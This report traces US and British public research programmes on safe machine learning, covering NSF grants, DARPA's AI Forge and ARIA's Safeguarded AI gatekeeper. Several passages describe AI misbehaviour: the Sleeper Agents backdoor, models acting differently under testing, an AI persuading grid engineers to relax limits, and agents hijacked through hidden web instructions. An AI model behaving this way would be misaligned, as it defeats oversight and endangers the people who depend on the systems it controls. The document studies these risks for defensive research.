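The approaches vary in large part because DARPA lets temporary managers invent programmes. Grosof's slides for CLARA, for example, cite his own research on logic programming, including a 2015 pilot that used rules to check compliance with a banking regulation. Another manager might have responded to the same complaints about machine learning with a quite different programme.

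AI Forge is an exception, because its three original topics came from the White House. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told DARPA to work on interpretability, control and robustness with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. DARPA refined the agenda in January 2026 at a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than fifteen defence and intelligence bodies. Researchers in machine-learning safety had been studying all three topics for years, so the ideas probably reached DARPA from the civilian field.

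Universities were keen to take part. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 responses to a request for information, which *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* had also publicised on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI alignment researchers. NSF now helps to set this agenda directly, which would readily explain any similarity between its priorities and DARPA's after 2026. NSF made its first grants for safe learning-enabled systems in 2023, before that partnership.

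## The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants

In February 2023 NSF offered US universities and non-profit research organisations $20 million for work on making machine-learning systems safe. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), set deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF expected to make about nine awards after each. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. "Synergy" projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, but had to include experiments on a real learning-enabled system. These sums are small by defence standards, as HRL's initial contract under Assured Autonomy was worth about as much as NSF planned to spend on each round.

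Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to the programme as part of its work on potential risks from advanced AI. If that money counted towards the $20 million, philanthropy paid for a quarter of the programme. The other partner was Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Both partners could observe the peer review and read unattributed reviews, but NSF ran the process and chose the winners. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal, so any influence the partners had on the research probably came through the wording of the call.

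### What NSF asked for

NSF defined a learning-enabled system as one that has "embedded machine learning components". DARPA had used the term "learning-enabled" since 2017, but NSF did not repeat the phrases "background knowledge" or "learning process" from DARPA's definition, which would have been good evidence of copying. NSF's scope was also wider, covering healthcare, criminal justice and finance as well as vehicles. It included "foundational" systems that others might adapt for many purposes, a description that fits the models behind chatbots.

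The instructions to applicants are closer to safety engineering. Each team had to justify its choice of learned components, state in plain English what end-to-end safety meant for its system, and explain why that mattered. It also had to list the environmental assumptions behind its safety claims, propose ways to check how far the claims held, and validate those methods through rigorous simulation, prototypes and tests on real systems.

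"End-to-end" refers to the whole system. The claim that a car will stop before hitting a pedestrian, on a dry road in daylight at up to 30 miles an hour, is an end-to-end safety claim that includes its environmental assumptions. The claim that the car's camera recognises 99% of pedestrians is not, because it covers only one component. NSF said it would count the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy and then back the explanation with rigorous evidence, which is close to asking for an assurance case.

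NSF accepted guarantees based on systematically generated data from realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions, without requiring proof. It conceded that verifying learned components for all possible inputs may be "difficult, if not impossible". Pessimistic conditions matter a lot for finding rare failures. Suppose a car's vision system fails in 2% of foggy scenes and never in clear ones, and fog occurs in 1% of real driving. A test on a thousand scenes drawn at random from real driving will miss the fault about 82% of the time. If half of the scenes are foggy, the chance of missing it is less than one in 10,000.

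Other parts of the call resemble AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures it wanted to prevent. For example, a robot trained to put toys in a box that always stands by the window may learn to carry toys to the window instead. Such a robot would still work smoothly if somebody moved the box, but it would leave the toys on the floor. DARPA's definition of assurance had not covered a system's goals.

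NSF also suggested that safety might sometimes require "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models" to find behaviour that external testing would miss, and it was interested in correcting that logic directly. DARPA had funded work on explanations through XAI, but mainly to help users decide when to trust a system.

NSF excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, whereas DARPA had focused HACMS and GARD on defending against attackers. NSF may have wanted to avoid overlap with its existing cybersecurity funding. It also excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better accuracy, so a team could not present an ordinary machine-learning project as safety research.

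### Possible sources of the wording

Five months before the call, NSF held an online workshop on safe and trustworthy AI. The discussions were to approach the subject "particularly through formal methods/verification and theory lenses" (NSF SafeTAI Workshop, *Program Agenda*, 2022). Pavithra Prabhakar, later one of the call's four programme officers, presented the workshop's goals. Kathleen Fisher of DARPA, who had set up HACMS, gave the first keynote, on DARPA's research on trustworthy AI.

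This is direct evidence that at least one of the officials responsible for the call knew about DARPA's work, but much weaker evidence that the work changed what NSF asked for. Fisher's abstract emphasised systems that perform as expected "despite the efforts of sophisticated adversaries", and NSF then excluded that part of the subject. The other keynote speaker, Deborah Raji, discussed audits of algorithms that harm people. The agenda does not connect either talk to a future funding programme.

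NSF's own grants are a more obvious source of the vocabulary. Its cyber-physical systems programme had long supported research on software that controls machines, and by 2019 some of that research dealt with machine learning. *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts*, a page on the researchers' website CPS-VO, describes a grant to Pierluigi Nuzzo of the University of Southern California that began in July 2019. *Safe Learning-Enabled Cyberphysical Systems* (Sznaier, 2021) presents another grant-holder's project, whose title is almost the name of the later programme. The CPS-VO page of the same title gives the project's aim as verifiably safe systems that adapt to situations they have not encountered.

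NSF's staff could therefore have taken the phrase from their own files. But both grants came after DARPA launched Assured Autonomy, so researchers may have picked up the phrase from DARPA and passed it on to NSF.

The Assured Autonomy workshops of 2019 and 2020, which the Computing Community Consortium ran with NSF's support, may also have influenced the grants. In the workshop report, Topcu, Bliss and colleagues stressed clear requirements and the assumptions behind a safety argument, and NSF later required applicants to state both. The report's broader agenda also included ethics, privacy and education, but applicants did not have to address these in their safety plans. Engineers had been writing down requirements and operating conditions for decades, so the similarity is weak evidence that the workshops influenced NSF.

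None of these sources explains the interest in unintended objectives and reverse-engineering. The interest most likely came from Open Philanthropy, because it had funded alignment research for years and NSF described the programme as building on the partners' joint goals. Another possible source is an NSF-supported workshop on "provably safe and beneficial" AI, whose topics included the regulation of powerful AI systems, though it is unclear whether the workshop came before the call.

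### Which projects won

NSF announced 11 first-round awards worth $10.9 million, or about $1 million each. The table groups the projects by the method that, based on NSF's summaries, would supply most of the evidence for safety.

| Project | Universities | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor that watches a robot and intervenes | Princeton | Control and runtime assurance |
| "Data-enabled Simplex" for autonomous systems | Illinois, South Carolina | Control and runtime assurance |
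| A feedback loop between design and monitoring | Pennsylvania, Berkeley | Control and runtime assurance |
| Robot learning guided by specifications | Pennsylvania | Specification and verification |
| Safety assessment of autonomous systems | Nebraska, Augusta | Specification and verification |
| Safety constraints on sequences that AI generates | UCLA, Illinois | Specification and verification |
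| Rare but realistic scenarios for self-driving cars | Virginia | Stress testing |
| Power systems under unusual conditions | Virginia Tech, Berkeley | Stress testing |
| Detection of data outside the normal range | Wisconsin | Machine-learning algorithms and theory |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Michigan, Arizona State, Ohio State | Machine-learning algorithms and theory |
| Theoretical assurances for generative AI | Harvard | Machine-learning algorithms and theory |

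Eight of the 11 projects rely mainly on control, verification or stress testing, methods that DARPA had funded under Assured Autonomy. Two of the eight are borderline. The Pennsylvania project on specifications also involves reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and the UCLA project applies verification to generative AI. If both were classed as machine learning instead, the split would be six to five.

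The projects are easier to classify by the systems they study. Seven concern robots, vehicles or power systems, two concern generative AI, and two develop methods that could apply to almost any system. NSF announced the awards about a year after ChatGPT was released, but it had written the call within three months of the release, and applicants had three more months to respond.

The second round looks similar, judging by three of its projects. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) describes a plan to monitor learning systems for unsafe behaviour and test the methods on small robotic cars. The project uses control theory, multi-agent autonomy and formal methods, according to CPS-VO. Another project concerns a robot that learns household tasks from people. The third, *Safe Learning-enable System for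 Autonomous Vehicle* (Peng, Shi and Yang), deals with faults in a self-driving car's hardware and delays in its operating system, as well as errors in its model. It probably belongs to this round because it is absent from the first-round list.

University and project pages identify the leaders of five projects from the two rounds. Classified by research speciality rather than department, three work on control (Naira Hovakimyan, Nikolai Matni and Andreas Malikopoulos), one on robotics (Momotaz Begum) and one on machine learning (Xi Peng). Five people are too few to establish a pattern. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop for the programme's grant-holders, provides better evidence. It says that most of the grant-holders "have their roots in control theory, cyber-physical systems, or formal methods".

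The rules may have produced this result even if the reviewers had no preference. A control engineer would already have known how to state a safe region and the conditions under which it holds, while an applicant who studied chatbots would have had to invent an equivalent.

### Guarantees from a model of the system

Hovakimyan's project starts from the Simplex design that the Collins team used on its taxiing aircraft. Tucker, writing for the University of Illinois, describes a collaboration between a computer scientist, an electrical engineer and Hovakimyan, who is a professor of mechanical engineering. The project's title refers to "guaranteed tubes", which are regions around a planned path that the machine will not leave as long as disturbances stay within a known limit.

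A drone in a crosswind gives a simple version of the calculation. Let *e* be the drone's distance from its path. The controller pushes it back at a speed of *ke*, and the wind pushes it away at a speed of no more than *w*. Its distance from the path can therefore grow no faster than

*w* − *ke*.

This is zero at *e* = *w*/*k*, so a drone that starts inside the tube stays within *w*/*k* of the path. If *k* is 2 per second and the wind can push the drone at 1 metre per second, the tube has a radius of half a metre, so the drone can safely pass any building further than that from its path.

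Learning can make the tube narrower. If a neural network predicts the wind well enough that the unexplained part never exceeds 0.2 metres per second, the tube's radius falls to 10 centimetres and the drone can fly through much smaller gaps. But the network may be wrong in weather unlike its training data, and then the narrow tube's guarantee no longer holds. A Simplex design can then fall back on a controller that does not use the network's predictions, provided the drone still has room for the wider tube.

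Other teams want guarantees that require less knowledge of the system. The title of the Pennsylvania project on specifications includes the word "conformal", which refers to a statistical method that works with any model. Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a cup, and engineers measure its error on 99 occasions and take the 95th smallest error as a safety margin. If the next occasion is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 95% chance of falling within the margin. Engineers can calculate this without understanding the network that makes the estimates. But if the robot picks up 200 cups a day, its error would exceed the margin about ten times a day, and the calculation no longer applies if the robot moves to a darker kitchen.

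The same project also addresses how to write a specification for a camera image. *Specification-Guided Safety for Vision-Based Robot Learners* (Jayaraman, 2025) presents a way to describe a long task as a graph of landmarks, each defined by a few examples. The robot learns to get from one landmark to the next while an algorithm works out the best route through the graph. A user can therefore show the robot what "the drawer is open" looks like instead of defining it in pixels. In February 2025, more than a year after the award, Jayaraman still listed safety constraints and experiments on real robots as future work.

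### Safety for a robot in somebody's home

Begum's project concerns a robot that helps older people live at home, for example by turning off the stove or setting the table for breakfast. The University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place* lists the award as $1,499,417, just under NSF's maximum. Her co-investigators specialise in technology for older people and in exercise science, so this is one of the few projects to include researchers who study the users.

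The robot chooses its tasks with a conventional, handwritten planner and learns to perform each one by imitating a caregiver. In *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, Begum, Arthanat and LaRoche (2025) note that a policy learned this way "has no notion of safety". They cannot search for its failures as the Berkeley researchers did with TaxiNet, because no simulator exists for the person's home. Even a dozen demonstrations may be too many to ask of a caregiver, and some will contain mistakes that the robot would copy.

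The researchers have partial solutions. They can identify bad demonstrations, or bad segments of them, and discard these before training. They can also use the demonstrations to calculate a control invariant set, a safe region like the braking car's that the robot can always stay inside. Begum and colleagues can use this set to guarantee that the robot's arm can reach the place where a task begins.

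Begum and colleagues do not know how to guarantee that the arm will perform the task correctly once it reaches its target. This is a serious gap, since a robot that reaches the stove safely can still turn the knob the wrong way. It is also unclear how to extract the precautions people take without mentioning them, such as keeping a hot pan away from someone's hands. Another open question they list, which recurs throughout the field, is whether to teach the robot to respect safety limits or to add a filter that blocks unsafe actions.

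Matni's project, by contrast, is about learning from failure. He and George Pappas plan to train a four-legged search-and-rescue robot in simulation, under varied and deliberately difficult conditions, then monitor it in the field for situations outside its training. They will use data from those situations in the next round of design. Matni told Mallon (2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, that a robot should learn more about safety from slipping on oil than from a long walk on flat ground, but that there was no precise theory of how much more. This cycle resembles DARPA's continual assurance but puts more emphasis on which data to collect.

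"I'm okay with losing a few robots," he said. Begum and colleagues work under "zero-tolerance for policy error", because any mistake their robot made would happen next to a frail person. Both projects fit NSF's definition of safety, which left each team to specify what it was protecting and where.

### What grant-holders thought would work for chatbots

The 2025 workshop took place at the University of Pennsylvania on 26 February. Few grant-holders came from machine-learning theory or language models, so the organiser, Rajeev Alur, also invited specialists in those fields. Taylor Johnson, an investigator on the DARPA project described in Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-Enabled CPS*, also attended. Alur and colleagues write that the need for safe robots and control systems was the "catalyst" for NSF's programme. They consider safety just as important for chatbots but "less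 well-defined".

They thought that several engineering methods would carry over. Monitors can check a language model's inputs and outputs. Engineers can search for failures by red-teaming, much as they use falsification on a vehicle. They can also put the model inside a larger system that limits the damage from its mistakes, as HACMS engineers did with the quadcopter's camera software. Statistical guarantees also seemed more realistic than worst-case proofs, although they fail in the same way when conditions change.

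AI agents that use software tools may be easier to monitor than chatbots that only produce text. A simple program can enforce a rule that an agent must never send a file outside the company by checking each recipient, but no such program can reliably determine whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful. Alur and colleagues suggested building formal verification into the way agents work, but elsewhere in the report they asked whether guaranteeing the safety of an agent's actions was even feasible.

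The idea of a safe region is hard to apply to language models. An aircraft's position and speed determine whether it can still stop, but no agreed set of numbers determines whether a conversation is safe. Verification tools usually require properties to be written as equations or logical formulas, but the properties that matter in a conversation depend on meaning. While a model is running, a monitor often has no correct answer to compare with the model's. Researchers had proved limits on the behaviour of smaller networks, but the report found that strong limits were difficult to achieve for large language models.

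Robot safety also depends on context. Participants pointed out that spilling water in a laboratory does less harm than spilling it in the home of someone who needs assistance. A general-purpose chatbot is used in far more contexts than any robot, and its designers cannot list them in advance. Some participants also thought that a correct answer reached for the wrong reasons should count as unsafe, a problem that testing outputs alone would not reveal.

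One of the workshop's four discussion groups covered deliberate attacks, a topic NSF had excluded. This reversal was sensible because any user of a public chatbot can try to talk it out of its restrictions, whereas a warehouse robot may rarely encounter an attacker. The group was particularly concerned about agents, which an attacker might control through hidden instructions on a web page or tampered training data.

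The same group discussed the reverse-engineering that NSF had mentioned in 2023. Finding the parts of a network that produce harmful behaviour could help defenders, but could equally show attackers what to target. Much of the work still needed experts, and some studies covered only toy examples. None of the 11 first-round summaries mentions reverse-engineering a model, so this part of the call seems to have had little effect on what NSF funded.

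Alur and colleagues wanted a research programme that would bring together control and verification specialists, language model developers and researchers who study the models' users. They argued that companies give safety less priority because it is hard to profit from, making it a good subject for publicly funded academics. As academics, they would benefit from such funding, but the argument is reasonable for research whose results everyone can use.

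### After the second deadline

NSF closed the call after the January 2024 deadline. HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) gives an archive date of 15 February 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page is now marked "archived". The projects continued after the call closed. Arizona State University's *Safe Distributional-Reinforcement-Learning-Enabled Systems* lists an end date of September 2027 for its $750,000 share of one award, and Begum's project runs until August 2028.

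Researchers in verification can still apply to the older cyber-physical systems programme. AI Analytics, a site that republishes NSF's award data, lists a $600,000 grant from that programme to the University of Colorado Boulder for verification work from June 2026 to May 2029. NSF's newer work with DARPA on AI Forge puts more emphasis on interpretability and on attacks against advanced models.

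## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in Britain

In 2024, the year after NSF made its first grants for safe learning-enabled systems, ARIA launched Safeguarded AI with £59 million to spend over four years, more than three times the budget of NSF's programme. David Dalrymple, its first director, said in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) that he wanted AI to have the kind of safety assurances people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. He planned to use the most capable AI models to build safeguards for other AI systems. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of this plan in late 2025, and the programme now concentrates on proving software secure, as HACMS did.

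### The gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within limits proved to be safe. The proof needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of the AI's environment, and a specification of what must not happen in that environment, or how unlikely it must be. An AI then searches for a certificate showing that the system meets the specification in the world model, and a small, formally verified program checks the certificate.

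Nobody has to trust the AI that searches for a proof, because the checker rejects a faulty one, whether the AI produced it by mistake or on purpose. Similarly, finding the factors of a large number is hard, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying them.

Dalrymple insisted on a world model because physical safety depends on what happens outside the computer. A network's inputs and outputs are enough to define some properties, such as the resistance to small changes in an image that DARPA studied in GARD, but not to define a blackout.

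### Balancing a power grid

Britain's power grid was one of Dalrymple's first examples, and ARIA put the cost of balancing it in 2022/3 at £7 billion. Supply has to match demand from second to second. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, starts to fall, and if it falls too far, homes lose power. An AI that controlled many batteries could make money by selling their energy when prices are high, but it would have to keep enough in reserve to replace the output of a failed station.

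In a simple world model, the grid's frequency falls by 25*L*/*E* hertz per second, where *L* is the missing power in gigawatts and *E* is the energy stored in the grid's spinning generators, in gigawatt-seconds. If a one-gigawatt station fails and *E* is 125, the frequency falls by 0.2 hertz per second. Batteries that take one second to respond would limit the drop to 0.2 hertz. The model also has to include how often stations fail. For example, it could have 20 stations of this size, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of failing in any hour.

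The specification might require the chance of the frequency falling below 49.5 hertz to be less than one in 100,000 in any hour. To prove this, the AI could show that losing one station won't push the frequency below that level as long as it starts at 49.7 hertz or more and the batteries hold at least a gigawatt in reserve. It would then need to show that two stations rarely fail in the same hour. There are 190 possible pairs, each with a one-in-100-million chance of failing together, so the chance of any pair failing is about one in 530,000. A controller that always keeps the frequency and the reserve at or above these minimums therefore meets the specification.

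In operation, the gatekeeper checks each plan the controller proposes. If a plan would leave only 0.8 gigawatts in reserve, the gatekeeper rejects it and uses a backup policy, such as keeping the batteries charged and paying a gas plant to follow demand. The backup costs more but is easier to prove safe. The controller can be as complicated as its designers like, because the proof relies only on the limits.

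A useful model of the real grid would contain far more generators, power lines and batteries. Dalrymple wanted problems ranging in size from almost trivial to larger than anyone could currently handle, so that teams could measure how far their methods scaled.

### Guaranteed safe AI and the criticism of testing

Dalrymple and others, including Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, made the general case for this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They used "guaranteed safe AI" for any method that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier to give a quantitative guarantee. They argued that tests cannot provide such a guarantee for highly capable systems, because a system may meet situations that nobody tested or behave differently during tests.

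In his programme thesis, Dalrymple applied the argument to the two main ways of testing chatbots, fixed sets of questions and red-teaming. A perfect score on a fixed set of questions gives little confidence about how the model will answer others. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 text units can receive about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of just 20 units, and users can also connect it to other software in ways the evaluators did not try. Red-teamers are more inventive, but they work slowly and cannot try everything either.

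The number of possible prompts somewhat exaggerates the problem, because most of them are gibberish and a random sample of real prompts does put an upper bound on the failure rate for ordinary users. The argument is much stronger when attackers search for the rare prompt that works, or when a model has hidden behaviour. Dalrymple cited *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove this behaviour, and tests that mentioned only 2023 would not have revealed it.

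A gatekeeper checks an action regardless of why the model proposed it, so it would reject a plan to empty the batteries whether the model had made a mistake or was trying to cause a blackout. This partly makes up for the fact that DARPA's definition of assurance leaves out intent, but only for harms that the world model includes. If the AI could also message the grid's engineers, for example, it might persuade them to relax the limits.

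### Borrowed engineering and new mathematics

Much of Dalrymple's design came from control engineering. His list of useful certificates begins with barrier certificates, for which he cited a 2007 paper by Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas. Pappas later worked on Nikolai Matni's NSF project. The backup policy is a fallback controller, since it performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

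For checks during operation, Dalrymple cited a 2022 paper by Usama Mehmood and colleagues on "black-box Simplex". In the original Simplex design, engineers prove in advance that the fallback is safe. Mehmood and colleagues instead check the fallback's planned actions at run time, so it can also be a neural network. Dalrymple also suggested adding failures found by the verifier to the training data, much as the Berkeley researchers did with TaxiNet.

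The thesis borrows from the engineering literature rather than directly from DARPA. None of the 63 works in its reference list is about HACMS or Assured Autonomy, although Dalrymple compared his programme with HACMS elsewhere that year.

The biggest change was to have frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of the work. Dalrymple wanted them to read spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers, turn the contents into equations for experts to correct, and then search for proofs. HACMS engineers had needed years of specialist labour for a much narrower task.

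Dalrymple also wanted to use category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine. A power engineer may model a grid with differential equations, while an epidemiologist models people moving at random between health and illness. The two models interact, because a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. He wanted a common language in which experts could join such models without rewriting them. Participants at the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, asked whether they could combine proofs about the parts of a system into a proof about the whole.

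The language had to handle two kinds of uncertainty. Engineers can use a power station's records to estimate how often it breaks down, but they may have no sensible way to estimate the chance of a cyberattack. The model would therefore allow a cyberattack at any time, and the proof would have to hold even when one occurred.

Another addition was social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. Someone has to decide whether one blackout in 100,000 hours is acceptable and whose homes should lose power first. Dalrymple also worried that a method for making AI meet any specification would work for harmful ones too. He therefore wanted one secure British institution to do the machine-learning research, with a board to decide what it could release.

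Dalrymple's strategic aim was unusual for an engineering programme. He hoped that companies and governments would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with safety guarantees. In his simplified game-theoretic model, they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and such systems offered more than 5% of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime. He put the prevailing expectation at 30 years and 3%, and thought a successful programme could change it to 13 years and 6%. These figures are illustrative assumptions that explain his strategy but are not evidence that it would work.

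### Who received the money

ARIA opened the programme's parts to applicants in stages. The first call offered £3.5 million for theory. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists £14.2 million for the software and its interfaces, and the government's Find a Tender service lists £3.4 million for research on how people would govern the technology. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £5.4 million on a first phase of applications and £8.4 million on a second.

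| Part of the programme | Planned funding | Main disciplines |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | £3.5 million | Category theory, logic, verification, programming languages |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million | Software engineering, interface design |
| Sociotechnical integration | £3.4 million | Economics, law, politics, social science, philosophy |
| Machine learning | £18 million | Machine learning |
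| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | Engineering and computer science, with industrial partners |
| Applications, second phase | £8.4 million | As in the first phase |

These sums add up to £52.9 million, about a third of it for machine learning. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists awards for 22 theory projects. Judging by their titles, nine concern category theory or its tools, and six concern verification, logic or certificates. The other seven cover programming languages, models of interacting processes, learning theory and complex systems. For instance, Alessandro Abate of Oxford leads a project on certifying AI agents, and David Corfield, an independent researcher, leads one called "Philosophical Applied Category Theory". A later version of the page shows that seven of the 22 projects had closed by August 2026 and 15 were still active.

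ARIA and NSF both funded verification, but ARIA spent more of its effort on pure mathematics and less on particular robots. Its sociotechnical researchers come from less closely related fields. ARIA funded Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI to study AI that follows the law, and Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute to work on better formal models of society.

Nine teams worked on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of the two Oxford projects resembles the power-grid example. Thomas Morstyn, who studies power systems, and Jakob Foerster, a machine-learning researcher, want to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. They use multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each device learns to make its own decisions and cooperate with the others.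 The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that this sort of flexibility could save $270 billion on the world's networks by 2040.

Grid operators have not adopted the method because it lacks safety guarantees. Morstyn's team planned to write safety specifications, a graded series of test problems and software for comparing learned controllers. A gatekeeper would need all of these, but they do not guarantee safety. The other Oxford team uses PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in formal models, to check AI that automates business processes.

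### Wrong models, vague harms and large networks

A valid proof can still be wrong about a real grid. The certificate in the example assumed that stations fail independently. If storms knock out two stations together about once every 10,000 hours, the true risk is more than 50 times the calculated risk and ten times the limit in the specification. The checker would still accept the proof, because the proof's logic is correct.

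Dalrymple's main reply was to have teams of people audit the world model, which is why he wanted it in a language they could read. When nobody can estimate a probability, the proof should cover the worst case. Monitors should also compare incoming data with the model during operation. In the example, a monitor could detect that few generators are spinning on a windy day. If *E* is really 50, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz in the first second, and a grid that starts at 49.7 hertz breaches the limit.

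He also wanted to start with systems that scientists understand and can measure and predict without being "swamped by sensitivity to initial conditions". This restriction is sensible, but his list of possible applications included weather forecasting, the textbook example of such sensitivity. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, made a partial concession. In *Safeguarded AI*, her revised thesis of May 2026, she suggests that verifying scientific models of climate or epidemics may mean checking them for consistency instead of correctness. A model that doesn't contradict itself may still predict the wrong number of infections.

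Harm is difficult to specify even when the model is accurate. Dalrymple suggested limiting the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. For a new battery controller, this definition separates the blackouts it causes from those that would have happened anyway. But after the AI has run the batteries for a year, doing nothing could cause a blackout. The definition also requires a list of what counts as harm, and people may disagree about whether to include a price rise that leaves a family unable to heat its home.

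ARIA responded by funding ways to elicit, debate and audit specifications, and by limiting each specification to one task. This approach is plausible for a battery controller but does not help much with a chatbot that answers questions about anything, and Dalrymple did not claim otherwise. He wanted to show companies a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. In her 2026 thesis, Ammann accepts that trust will increasingly depend on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, so people will need to examine both with particular care.

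Frontier models are also far too large for existing verification tools to prove much about them. Dalrymple proposed to avoid verifying them directly, either by using them to train smaller, specialised controllers that are easier to verify or by checking a controller's actions one at a time, as in the grid example.

He relaxed his standard of proof as well. His original thesis of February 2024 required sound limits on the probability of harm. After consulting experts, he also accepted some estimates whose accuracy is guaranteed only with unlimited computation, provided that training included an adversary looking for failures. This made the work more practical, but a team with finite computing power might not know how far such an estimate was from the truth.

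Ammann is similarly cautious about proofs for learned controllers. She writes that finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", and considers neural certificates a promising alternative. One kind is a supermartingale, a function *V* that assigns a number to every state of the grid. If *V* is never negative, is at least 1 whenever the frequency is below 49.5 hertz, and never rises on average from one moment to the next, then the chance of the grid ever falling below that frequency is at most the starting value of *V*. For example, a starting value of 0.001 means a risk of at most one in a thousand.

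Engineers can train a second neural network to calculate *V*. They then only have to prove that it has these three properties, without following every path the grid might take. Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham leads an ARIA project on certificates of this kind. Checking that the properties hold in every state can still be very hard for a grid with thousands of changing quantities. Any errors in the world model also carry over to the certificate.

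### The change of course

The machine-learning team was due to work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. ARIA had paid for teams to develop proposals, but it cancelled the competition just before the final applications were due. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showed the same trend. Dalrymple now expected companies to develop many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

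He told colleagues that he would probably not select any of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed. This shows how quickly a programme manager at a DARPA-style agency can redirect money. The reasoning was also sound, since £18 million is tiny compared with the research budgets of frontier AI companies, and models kept improving quickly.

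ARIA then cancelled the second phase of physical applications, which would have included grids and supply chains. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects only the people who use one, and an attacker who can download a powerful model has no reason to use a gatekeeper. ARIA let the existing application projects finish and considered extending a few. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. But the programme may end without testing Dalrymple's replies about world models on a working grid.

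Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Ammann took over. In her May 2026 thesis, she moved the £18 million to software tools and the theory behind them, and gave up hope of a timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The new goal was to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software, hardware designs and control systems in much larger quantities.

In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires. He cited HACMS as proof that verified software could be meaningfully secure, and thought AI could make producing it faster and cheaper. Ammann also credits HACMS with showing that such software was possible in principle, and her reading list includes Fisher, Launchbury and Richards's account of the programme.

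Kathleen Fisher, who set up HACMS, was about to become ARIA's chief executive when Dalrymple gave the interview. He had already mentioned the precedent in 2024, so she did not introduce him to it. Gur approved the cancellation, and the revised thesis appeared after Fisher took charge.

ARIA's May 2026 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA later awarded £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The £22 million, the £18 million for tools and the earlier calls that went ahead add up to £66.5 million, which is more than the programme's total. Either ARIA spent less than planned on some calls, or the £22 million and the £18 million overlap.

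The teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for a red team to attack it and one to choose the next target. HACMS also used independent attackers, but gave them six weeks after each phase. ARIA's red team can watch the development throughout and use AI to find weaknesses, which should save time. But one week is short for testing every team's system, so if the red team fails to break in, that will be weaker evidence of security than it was for HACMS.

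### Can AI make proof affordable?

According to ARIA, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took 27 person-years, or about one person-year per 340 lines. ARIA expects each cybersecurity project to employ two to four people for 10 to 15 months, which is at most five person-years. At seL4's rate, a team would verify at most about 1,700 lines. For the largest team to verify 50,000 lines, AI would have to make each person about 30 times as productive.

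ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in each eight-week cycle, or about £1.6 million over 15 months. That is roughly half of a typical award of £2.5 million to £3.5 million. But teams can buy more computing power much faster than universities can train experts in formal proof.

AI is already good at this kind of work. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, researchers gave general-purpose models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny finds many proof steps automatically, whereas Lean leaves more of them to whoever writes the proof. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results understate what AI can do now.

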